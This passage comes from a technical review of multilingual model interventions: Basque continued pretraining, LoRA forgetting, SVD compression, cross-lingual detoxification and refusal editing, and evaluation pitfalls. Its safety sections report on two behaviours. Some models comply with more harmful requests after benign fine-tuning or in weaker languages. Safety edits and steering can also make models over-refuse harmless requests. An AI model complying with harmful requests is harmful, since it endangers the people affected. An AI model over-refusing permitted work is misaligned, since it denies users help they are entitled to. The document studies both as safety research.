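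| Training | Perplexity | Basque tasks (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| All weights, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| All weights, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| All weights, English in the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
| All weights, Basque only, with averaging | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 |
| LoRA at rank 512, Basque only | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |

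The models trained with and without English predict Basque text about equally well, but only the one trained with English improved much on the tasks. Without English, Copain accuracy fell to 20%, worse than picking an item from each list at random (31%). The model had evidently stopped following the pattern of the examples. Most of the damage happened in the first few training steps, which is why including English early in training was enough.

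Elhady and colleagues connect this to how far the weights move. After 1,000 steps, the weights had moved 15 times as far without English as with it. Averaging the current weights with earlier ones during training limits this movement and worked about as well as adding English. LoRA also limits the movement and preserved most of the Copain accuracy, but its score on the Basque tasks was barely above the 25.6% expected from guessing.

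The LoRA model predicts Basque nearly as well as the fully trained one, so it must have learned a good deal of the language but lacked the ability to use it on the tasks. This counts against Elhady and colleagues' suggestion that too tight a limit on the weights prevents the model from learning the language. They tested only one LoRA setting and did not combine LoRA with English data, which would have been the most useful comparison for an operator. They also note that earlier work with tuned settings found LoRA better than full training for low-resource languages when the mixture had no English.

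English mattered less for models that already knew some Basque. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the Basque tasks rose from 42.3% to 55.8% with English and 54.8% without it, and Copain accuracy hardly changed. The same model lost reading comprehension in the 200-language study, so a lack of English is probably not the whole reason for that loss. However, the Basque runs also differed from that study by training all the weights on billions of tokens in one language.

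Instruction tuning may work best when most of the examples are in English. When Wijewardhana and colleagues trained on 2,000 XNLI examples, the Urdu score was 62.7 with only English examples and 52.3 with only Urdu ones. In their main experiments with LoRA, replacing 1% of 5,000 English examples with non-English ones raised the average in the target languages from 66.3 to 68.8, while replacing 10% or 50% lowered it to about 65. This may be partly because XNLI's non-English training examples are machine translations. For a task like this, the model mostly needs to learn what to do, and it seems to learn that best from English. But 50 examples would not be enough to adapt it to a language it barely knows.

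### Does LoRA forget less than full training?

The best-known claim about LoRA and forgetting is the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. According to Liu and Niehues, the paper found that LoRA reduces forgetting when researchers adapt models to code or maths.

Liu and Niehues did not find this advantage in translation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate between English and a few other languages, once by updating all weights and once with LoRA at rank 8. They then tested the models on languages and language pairs missing from the training data. LoRA and full training forgot about equally, both with 117,000 sentence pairs and with 54 million. The paper shows this comparison only in scatter plots, so it may hide small differences. Across their models, forgetting depended more on scale and was worst for small models trained on a lot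 of data.

Their explanation is that the model could already translate, so training didn't have to change it much, whereas code and maths require larger changes. The Basque results fit this explanation. Basque made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's original training data, so training on it required a drastic change, and LoRA preserved far more of the Copain accuracy than full training on Basque alone. The difference in rank can't explain the disagreement, because the translation experiment used rank 8 and the Basque one used rank 512, and a lower rank should limit forgetting more. So LoRA probably reduces forgetting, compared with full training, when the new data is very different from what the model knows, and has little advantage otherwise. This conclusion rests on a handful of experiments, each with only one or a few LoRA settings.

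LoRA can also cause language confusion. Liu and Niehues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on translation between English and five languages, including German and Czech. On new pairings of these languages, such as German to Czech, the share of outputs in the right language fell from 85% to 22%. The model had apparently learned to translate any German input into English. Writing the instructions in the target language, in both training and testing, raised the share to 82% and made translations better than before training. The same LoRA training improved translation from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, which were not in the training data, so a test that covered only new languages would have missed the language confusion.

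### Compressing the weights with SVD

Unlike LoRA, truncated SVD replaces the weights themselves with a low-rank approximation, usually to save memory. SVD, which served earlier to find language directions in activations, writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are in descending order. Keeping the first $k$ pieces gives the rank-$k$ approximation with the smallest sum of squared errors over all entries.

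A rank-$k$ factorization of a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix stores $8192k$ numbers, so it saves space only if $k$ is below 2,048. Reducing storage by 30% limits the rank to about 1,433. A useful update can have rank 2 or 8, but approximating the weights themselves requires a much higher rank.

Even that approximation is poor if it ignores how the model uses the matrix. *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain SVD ruined LLaMA-7B when it removed just 10% of the weights. Better methods run calibration text through the model and minimise the error on the inputs the matrix receives. A language missing from that text may rely on directions that these methods discard.

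For example, let $W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ and keep one piece. Plain SVD keeps the first, since 3 is greater than 2. Suppose that in the English calibration text, the first input number typically has size 1 and the second size 4, and that they vary independently. They then typically contribute $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $2 \times 4 = 8$ to the output, so a calibrated method keeps the second piece. For the English input $(1, 4)$, the output changes from $(3, 8)$ to $(0, 8)$. For a Chinese input of $(4, 1)$, almost all of the output is lost, as it changes from $(12, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$.

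The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-7B after compression with SVD-LLM, a method of this kind. The calibration text came from the English WikiText-2 data set.

| Weights removed | English (WikiText-2) | English (C4 web text) | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| 20% | 7.9 | 15.9 | 48.1 | 38.3 |
| 30% | 9.5 | 25.8 | 688 | 813 |

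At 30%, perplexity rises to 3.5 times its previous level on other English text and to more than 100 times on Chinese and Japanese. Someone who tested this model only in English could easily miss that it had become useless in the other two languages.

Lu and colleagues propose using most of the rank for the calibrated approximation and a small part for an ordinary SVD of the remaining error. The ordinary SVD doesn't depend on the calibration text. When it gets a fifth of the rank, perplexity at 30% falls to 250 in Chinese and 205 in Japanese, a large improvement that still leaves the model unusable in both languages.

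They attribute the collapse to Chinese and Japanese producing activations that differ from those of the calibration text, with average similarities of 0.46 and 0.45. But average similarity can't explain the collapse by itself, because SNIPS, one of the English test sets, has a similarity of just 0.52 and its perplexity only tripled.

Not every model collapsed. After the same 30% compression, Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 18.6 in Chinese and 14.9 in Japanese, and the larger LLaMA-30B had 15.8 and 17.6. The paper gives no uncompressed scores for these models, so the size of their losses is unknown. The evidence is thin overall, since it comes from one study that tested only two languages other than English and measured only perplexity. The study also didn't try multilingual calibration text, the most obvious remedy.

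A study of pruning suggests what that remedy might achieve. In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) used SparseGPT to set half the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to zero. Perplexity was 34.4 in Arabic and 28.6 in Swahili with English calibration text, compared with 17.2 and 14.0 when the calibration text was in the language being tested.

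Calibrating in the test language was less reliable for task accuracy, giving the best result in only 26 of 50 comparisons across two pruning methods and two 8-billion-parameter models. Kurz and colleagues still consider it a reasonable choice because it usually came close to the best result in the other comparisons. These comparisons did not test truncated SVD, and the finding may not carry over, because pruning can keep any individual weight while truncated SVD has to discard whole directions.

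## Extending safer behaviour from one language to others

The data used to make models safer is mostly in English, so users of other languages depend on the safer behaviour carrying over to their languages. Researchers measure two kinds of harm, and a change can carry over for one but not the other. The first is toxicity, meaning insults, threats or obscenity in the model's text. The second is compliance with harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse even if its answer would be polite.

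### English training that lowers toxicity elsewhere

The clearest success is in reducing toxicity. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here makes the non-toxic continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The toxicity columns show how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

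| Model | Toxic before (%) | Toxic after (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Distinct word pairs before | Distinct word pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 23.7 | 0.825 | 0.807 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 25.4 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 0.801 | 0.756 |
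| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 0.803 | 0.743 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 0.781 | 0.660 |

Fluency and variety both declined. Perplexity rose by 13 to 37%, and Aya's continuations became noticeably more repetitive. On three multiple-choice tests in four languages, BLOOM 7.1B's accuracy changed by less than a point. But it scored only 27 to 29% on one of them, MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so that test could hardly have shown any damage.

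Toxicity fell less in the four larger models. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained all the weights of the two small models but used LoRA adapters on the others.

### Why toxicity training can transfer

The proposed explanation is that languages share the part of the model the training changes. To test this in mGPT, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on English text to find a direction for toxicity. They then looked for MLP neurons whose output points in that direction and that are active when English prompts lead to toxic text. Only 36 of 196,608 neurons met both conditions.

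Some of these neurons raise the probability of related words in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. They also activate on toxic prompts in many languages. Lowering the activations of all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training in English also lowered their activations in every language.

Extending safer behaviour from one language to others differs from editing a fact, which depends on a key that can be very different in Hindi and English. With safer behaviour, the languages at least partly share both the input that activates a neuron and the words that neuron promotes.

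If transfer depends on representations shared between languages, the training should work best in languages that the model represents most like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often a prompt's hidden state was closest to that of its English translation. Its correlation with the drop in toxicity was 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. These four also had the least training text of the 17 languages, which makes it hard to separate the effect of similarity to English from that of the model's general ability in a language. The study couldn't include low-resource languages because the toxicity classifier doesn't support them.

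But English training doesn't always help. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. They then asked it to complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Before training, average toxicity was 23 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the change after training, and negative numbers mean less toxic text.

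| Training language | Average over seven test languages | In the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 | −16.2 |
| German | −9.3 | −12.8 |
| Arabic | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Russian | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| English | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Chinese | +8.2 | not tested |
| Hindi | +9.6 | +12.7 |

(The paper's text credits English with a reduction of 2.34 points, but that is the Arabic figure in its table.)

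Beniwal and colleagues conclude that training works better in Indo-European languages, but Hindi, which is Indo-European, gave the worst result. Training in Hindi made even the Hindi output more toxic, so the problem can't simply be a failure to transfer. One possible reason is that neutral sentences only show the model what to write, whereas DPO also shows it what to avoid. Training on these sentences may also have weakened Aya's existing safety training.

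### Refusing harmful requests

Transfer is less reliable for refusals. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly to other languages, even Chinese. This may be because a model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words, but to refuse a harmful request it has to recognise what the user wants.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to produce refusals with knowledge editing. Its main method, DINM, compares a model's activations for safe and unsafe text to choose where to edit, then changes the weights there so that the model gives a safe answer. The study edited six models in English and tested them in eight other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Bengali and Malay. The effect didn't carry over well for most models. The main exception was Qwen2-7B with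 DINM, which was also the only combination that worked consistently when the edit and test languages were the same. So the editing method itself is often the problem, particularly in Bengali and Hindi.

In an initial test with strong edits, unsafe answers nearly disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B mostly produced useless repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels this harmless, so Dong and colleagues also count repetitive answers as failures, which most safety studies don't do.

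### Moving other languages towards English safety

Another approach is to make harmful requests in other languages activate the same neurons as they do in English. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first select "safety neurons", MLP neurons whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then calculate a change to the weights that feed these neurons. In column notation, before a last step that reduces its rank, the change is

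$$\Delta = D X^\top\,(XX^\top + \gamma ZZ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in the weaker languages, and the columns of $Z$ are their inputs for harmless prompts. $D$ is the difference between the activations that the English versions of the harmful prompts produce and the current activations. This is MEMIT's formula, with harmful prompts in place of the new facts and harmless prompts in place of the old ones.

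Suppose a harmful prompt in Bengali has the input $(1, 1)$ and gives a safety neuron an activation of 1, compared with 5 in English. A harmless prompt has the input $(0, 1)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the change is $\Delta = (4, 0)$.

| Prompt | Input | Added activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, used in the calculation | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Harmless, used in the calculation | (0, 1) | 0 |
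| Harmful, in a language with a different representation | (0.2, 1) | 0.8 |
| Harmless, but similar to a harmful one | (0.9, 1) | 3.6 |

The third row shows how the edit can fail to work in a language, and the last row shows how it can lead to over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request.

The researchers tested the method with 313 harmful prompts in each language. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit for four of the seven models.

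| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 61 → 14 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 64 → 4 | 12 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 31 → 4 | 10 → 2 | 64 → 7 | 21 → 6 |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 81 → 15 | 39 → 9 |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 157 → 112 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 100 → 41 | 48 → 24 |

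The paper calls the gains "particularly pronounced" for low-resource languages. The edit prevents many unsafe answers in Bengali, but Bengali starts with far more of them. In all seven models, the smallest percentage improvement is in either Bengali or Hebrew. On Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali had 6 times as many unsafe answers as English before the edit and 20 times as many afterwards. Unsafe answers in Hebrew increased slightly on the two Llama models, which could be noise, but the edit clearly didn't help there.

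Accuracy usually fell by less than one point on MGSM and a multilingual version of MMLU, although Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on the latter. The result depends heavily on the example prompts used in the calculation. Leaving out one of the two sets lowered Llama-3.2-1B's MGSM score from 18.4% to 11.0%, and leaving out the other lowered it to 0.1%. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal, which is the most obvious risk of strengthening safety neurons.

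Training in several languages had a larger effect in Bengali. *MPO* (2025), a form of multilingual preference tuning, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers in Bengali from 98 to 25, and adding the edit reduced them to 11.

### Does transfer follow shared representations?

Liang and colleagues found that high-resource languages have more safety neurons in common than low-resource ones do. This fits their first experiment, in which amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at neurons in the attention matrices instead. They found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B tend to comply with fewer harmful requests in languages that share more safety neurons with English. As with toxicity, more training text could produce both the overlap and the better behaviour. Studies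 of refusal directions, which are directions in activation space associated with refusing, have found a similar pattern. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) reports that the direction appears to be shared among languages with strong safety training, but that directions taken from some low-resource languages do not work.

*Soteria* allows a broader comparison by resource level. In *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), the researchers look for attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that matter for simple tasks in each language, such as naming a country's capital. They also train a copy of the model on harmful answers. They then move the output weights of the selected heads away from that copy:

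$$W_{\text{safe}} = W - \lambda\,(W_{\text{harmful}} - W)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a weight of 2.0 that became 2.5 in the harmful copy changes to 1.5. The method changes about 3% of the model's weights. One version uses the same heads for every language, choosing those that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the MultiJail test that led to an unsafe answer, averaging the method's published results over four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

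| Languages | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German) | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56% |
| Medium-resource (Hindi, Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian) | 29.6 | 19.3 | 35% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Tamil, Telugu) | 25.6 | 17.4 | 32% |

The explanation predicts this order, and three of the four models show it individually. The exception is Mistral, which had its largest relative reduction in the low-resource languages. Even before the change, it gave unsafe answers to only 5% of the Telugu requests, perhaps because it writes Telugu too poorly to give a usable answer. A low rate of unsafe answers therefore doesn't always indicate good safety training.

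With the shared version of *Soteria*, Phi-3.5 became less safe in five of the twelve languages on XThreatBench, the researchers' own test. In Thai, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 16%. This contradicts the paper's statement that the shared version consistently lowers the rate in all languages. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA hardly changed with *Soteria*, but these are English tests, and neither measures over-refusal.

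The evidence supports shared representations as part of the explanation for how well safer behaviour transfers between languages. Other factors may contribute, because the languages with the least overlap also tend to have the least training text and the weakest safety training to begin with.

### Safety side effects of other changes

Interventions unrelated to safety can also change how safely a model behaves. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors affected how well models resisted attempts to get around their safety training, and that the effect grew with model size. The vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also warns that vectors built for harmless purposes can interfere with refusals and reduce fluency. Operators who steer a model towards Swahili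 should therefore test which requests it refuses, as well as the quality of its Swahili.

Steering a model towards refusal by adding the same vector to every input also makes it reject harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead learns a matrix that computes the vector from the current hidden state, so that the vector is close to zero for harmless prompts and points towards refusal for harmful ones. In a multilingual model, this would work only if the matrix also produced refusal vectors for harmful prompts in the other languages.

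*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods for reducing toxicity can also suppress legitimate speech, including dialects, mixed-language text and expressions of identity. A lower toxicity score could partly reflect this suppression.

For LoRA, the best evidence comes from *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples, which they had translated from English into eight other languages. They then tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language. In Gemma-3-1B, compliance often doubled in both, with Irish as the exception. In Llama-3.2-3B, compliance rose in English after training in any of the nine languages, but in the training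 language for only four.

Changes in general ability don't explain these results. As compliance rose, scores on a short version of MMLU rose in some models and fell in another. In Qwen3-0.6B, compliance mostly fell, but the model also followed fewer harmless instructions, so it may have deteriorated overall. The LoRA updates were unusually strong, with a scaling factor $\alpha/r$ of 8, but safety also shifted when the factor was 2. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites similar damage from fine-tuning on harmless data in new languages, which is what adapting a model to a low-resource language involves.

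Testing a model only in English can miss safety problems in other languages. After training in other languages, Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, but the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many in Portuguese as before. Someone who tested only in English would probably have considered the new models safer. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test how training in Portuguese affects other languages such as Hindi, so even a test in both English and the training language can miss a problem. When a change may affect safety, an operator has to check it in every language the model serves, including languages not used to make the change.

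## Measuring side effects across languages

Operators can rarely test every language on every task, so they have to pick the tests most likely to reveal damage. The following plan is for a hypothetical vector that steers Llama towards Slovak, but it would also suit an edited fact or a LoRA update.

1. Run the unmodified model on every test first, and save its answers as well as its scores. Otherwise, existing weaknesses can look like damage. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 35.7% on about half of a set of unrelated facts and zero on the rest, by one of two measures.
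2. Choose the layer, strength or rank on questions that appear in none of the tests.
3. Test the intended language (Slovak), a related one (Czech), a distant one (Korean) and a low-resource one (Swahili). Add English if users write in it.
4. In each language, test an unrelated task such as maths, some unrelated facts, and open-ended text several paragraphs long. Multiple-choice questions can't reveal repetition or broken grammar. If the change might affect safety, include harmful and harmless requests.
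5. Repeat everything with a plain instruction instead of the change, and with several random changes of equal size.

For steering, the random control is a random vector of the same norm, added at the same layer. For a rank-one edit $rk^\top$, it is fairer to keep $k$ and randomise only $r$. A random $k$ with 14,336 entries typically has a cosine similarity of less than 0.01 with any real key, so an edit that used one would do almost nothing.

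### How language identifiers and model judges mislead

Language identifiers have trouble with short texts and related languages. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects sentences that are correct in two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" (It is a huge problem), which is both Czech and Slovak. The identifier fastText labelled 62% of these Czech-Slovak sentences as Slovak, while OpenLID labelled 91% as Czech. Three of the four identifiers tested, including fastText, failed completely on Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian written in Latin letters.

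Longer answers help, and an operator can also measure the identifier's errors on human-written text and correct for them. Suppose it labels 85% of real Slovak texts and 10% of real Czech ones as Slovak. If all steered answers are in one of these languages and the identifier labels 55% as Slovak, the true share is

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.10}{0.85 - 0.10} = 60\%$$

Another option is to combine several language identifiers. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) found that this improves precision but misses much more of the text in low-resource languages.

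Model judges can be inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same correct answers in different languages and asked whether each answer was correct. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On maths problems, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that its verdicts on the same answer in two languages conflicted about a fifth of the time. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages.

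Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is when nearly all verdicts are the same. On reading questions, Aya-Expanse had a kappa of only 0.30, but it accepted 97% of the answers, so its verdicts still matched in about 96% of comparisons. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that researchers tend to trust LLM judges too much and often use only one. *CLaS-Bench* used a single 8-billion-parameter judge for all 32 languages. Native speakers should therefore rate a sample of answers in each language, without knowing which ones come from the modified model.

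### Why edit scores can overstate success

Many editing studies feed the correct answer to the model during the test, which is known as teacher forcing. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model sees "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. Many also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter by editing Llama 3 8B's answers to English questions, one edit at a time. The table shows the success rates in percent.

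| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer fed in | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Free generation, cut at the correct length | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| The same, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| Free generation until the model stops | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 |

Teacher forcing inflates these scores by less than four points, but the difference was 8 to 14 points when the prompt included task instructions. The large drop in scores comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own, because it often gives the correct answer and then repeats it or adds something false.

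On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5% in a realistic test, compared with about 96% under the usual conditions. Excluding two weak methods raises the realistic-test average to 52%.

CounterFact's test of which answer is more probable has a similar problem. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 95.7% when ranking a supplied answer but only 19.6% when writing one. The efficacy scores of Verma and colleagues therefore don't show how often someone asking in Hindi would see the new answer.

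An edited model may also have learned to give the new answer to any similar question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests this with negated questions, for which the new answer is wrong. Edited models gave the new answer so often that little of their apparent success remained. The plan could include a few negated questions in each test language with little extra work.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that exact matching rejects synonyms and differences in format, so it can understate success. The problem is probably worse in languages that change the endings of names or allow several spellings of foreign ones.

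### Reference texts and translated tests

Perplexity on a reference translation measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, so lower perplexity doesn't show that the model translates better. Srivastava and colleagues' adapters mostly improved the prediction of reference translations, but all of them lowered scores on Belebele, a reading comprehension benchmark.

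Finding an existing translation is easier than writing one. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) changed the activations of language-related neurons and as much as doubled the accuracy of matching texts across languages. This is useful for search, but matching doesn't require the model to write any text.

Translated tests mostly miss local knowledge. *Global MMLU* (2024) finds that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, with a bias towards Western topics, and translating the questions doesn't change the knowledge they require. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found gaps of more than 20 points between locally written and translated questions for some models and languages. Comparing scores on a translated test before and after an intervention is still valid for what the test covers. But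 if steering towards English made a model lose knowledge of Slovak history, translated MMLU questions would hardly show it.

### How large a change has to be

If a model solves 70% of the 250 MGSM problems in one language, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{250}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 76%. A change of one point is only two or three problems, so it says little in a single language.

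Treating the scores before and after as independent samples gives a standard error of about 4.1 points for their difference. But both runs use the same problems, and most answers stay equally right or wrong. A paired test uses only the ones that change. If $b$ wrong answers become right and $c$ right answers become wrong, out of $n$ problems, then

$$\text{change} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

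Here are three invented results, in percentage points:

| Became right | Became wrong | Change | Standard error, paired | Standard error, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | +1.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 5 | +6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The six-point gain is three standard errors in the paired test but only 1.5 in the unpaired one. The 1.2-point gain is unclear in both tests, and the operator would need about 2,700 problems to reduce its standard error to half a point. In the last row, accuracy is unchanged even though 30 previously correct answers are now wrong, which is a good reason to save the individual answers.

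Averaging over languages also reduces the standard error. If the 1.2-point gain appeared in all 11 MGSM languages and the results were independent, the standard error of the average would be $1.6/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.5$. But the languages share the same 250 problems, so their results are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of languages, the standard error would be 0.9. To account for the correlation, an operator can average each problem's change over the languages and then compute the standard error from the 250 averages. If answers changed at a similar rate in Zhao and colleagues' work, their average gain of 0.9 points on Qwen-2.5-7B is only one to two standard errors.

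An average can also hide a serious loss, since a 10-point drop in Swahili and a one-point gain in each of the other ten languages cancel out. Testing each language separately avoids this, but 11 tests at the 5% level have up to a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent. A drop that appears in only one language therefore needs a second test with new questions.

### Separating preference from utility

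A steered model may fail to answer in Slovak because it still prefers Czech or because it can no longer write a proper answer at all. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a paper from the ACL 2026 conference, offer a way to tell these apart. They begin by writing steering, LoRA and weight tuning as one kind of update to a linear step in the model:

$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$$

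Here $b$ is a constant vector that the step adds to every input. Steering changes only $b$, LoRA adds a low-rank $\Delta W$, and ordinary weight tuning can change both $W$ and $b$. $m$ scales the update, so for a steering vector it is the steering strength.

Xu and colleagues then take two answers to the same prompt that differ in one trait, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. With $P_+$ and $P_-$ for their probabilities, they define

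$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

For language, the pair could be a Slovak answer and its Czech translation. The probabilities in this example are invented, and much larger than those of real answers:

| Steering | Slovak answer | Czech answer | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Moderate | 0.06 | 0.015 | 1.4 | −2.5 |
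| Strong | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 2.8 | −4.8 |

Moderate steering makes the Slovak answer more likely than the other answer, with almost no side effects. Strong steering widens this gap but makes both answers unlikely, so the model is probably writing something else.

With all three kinds of update, preference in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at first changed roughly in proportion to $m$ and then levelled off, while utility was highest near $m = 0$ and fell as the update grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong updates push hidden states out of the region that later layers can handle. Their curves fit the data well, with $R^2$ mostly above 0.95, but the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence for this explanation.

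The training method mattered more than the kind of update. On AxBench, a test of steering towards concepts, a model judge rated the concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. With SPLIT, the paper's training method, the combined score on Gemma was between 1.62 and 1.65 for all three kinds of update, while an untrained DiffMean vector scored 1.06. (SPLIT doesn't always win, since another training method, RePS, did slightly better on Gemma with LoRA and with weight tuning.)

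These experiments were all in English, and the method needs care in other languages. It assumes that the model is equally capable of writing both answers, which is unlikely if one is in English and the other in Swahili. If an update improved the model's Swahili, the method would count part of the improvement as a stronger preference for Swahili. The probabilities also come from feeding in complete answers, so they can't replace a test of free generation.

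### Comparing methods at equal effect

Comparing two methods at a single strength each is misleading because preference trades off against utility. Suppose method A puts 95% of answers in Slovak and lowers the Czech maths score by 6 points, while method B puts 80% in Slovak and lowers the score by 2. If A at a lower strength also reaches 80% but lowers the score by only 1 point, A is the better choice at that level. An operator can check for this by running each method at several strengths and plotting damage against success, with one curve for each test language.

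*KLOD* (2026) shows that settings with nearly equal edit success can differ widely in general ability. After 3,000 English edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, four settings reproduced 99.6 to 99.8% of the new answers in free generation, but their general ability scores ranged from 42 to 61. The setting that scored highest for general ability did worst on paraphrased questions (48%), so edit success also needs more than one measure.

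In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) report that steering made answers much less relevant. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in English, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers' relevance and coherence from 0 to 100. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. But these averages apparently cover all the steering strengths they tried, including some at which relevance was close to zero, so the losses from well-tuned steering should be smaller. The behaviours were most pronounced at low to moderate strengths.

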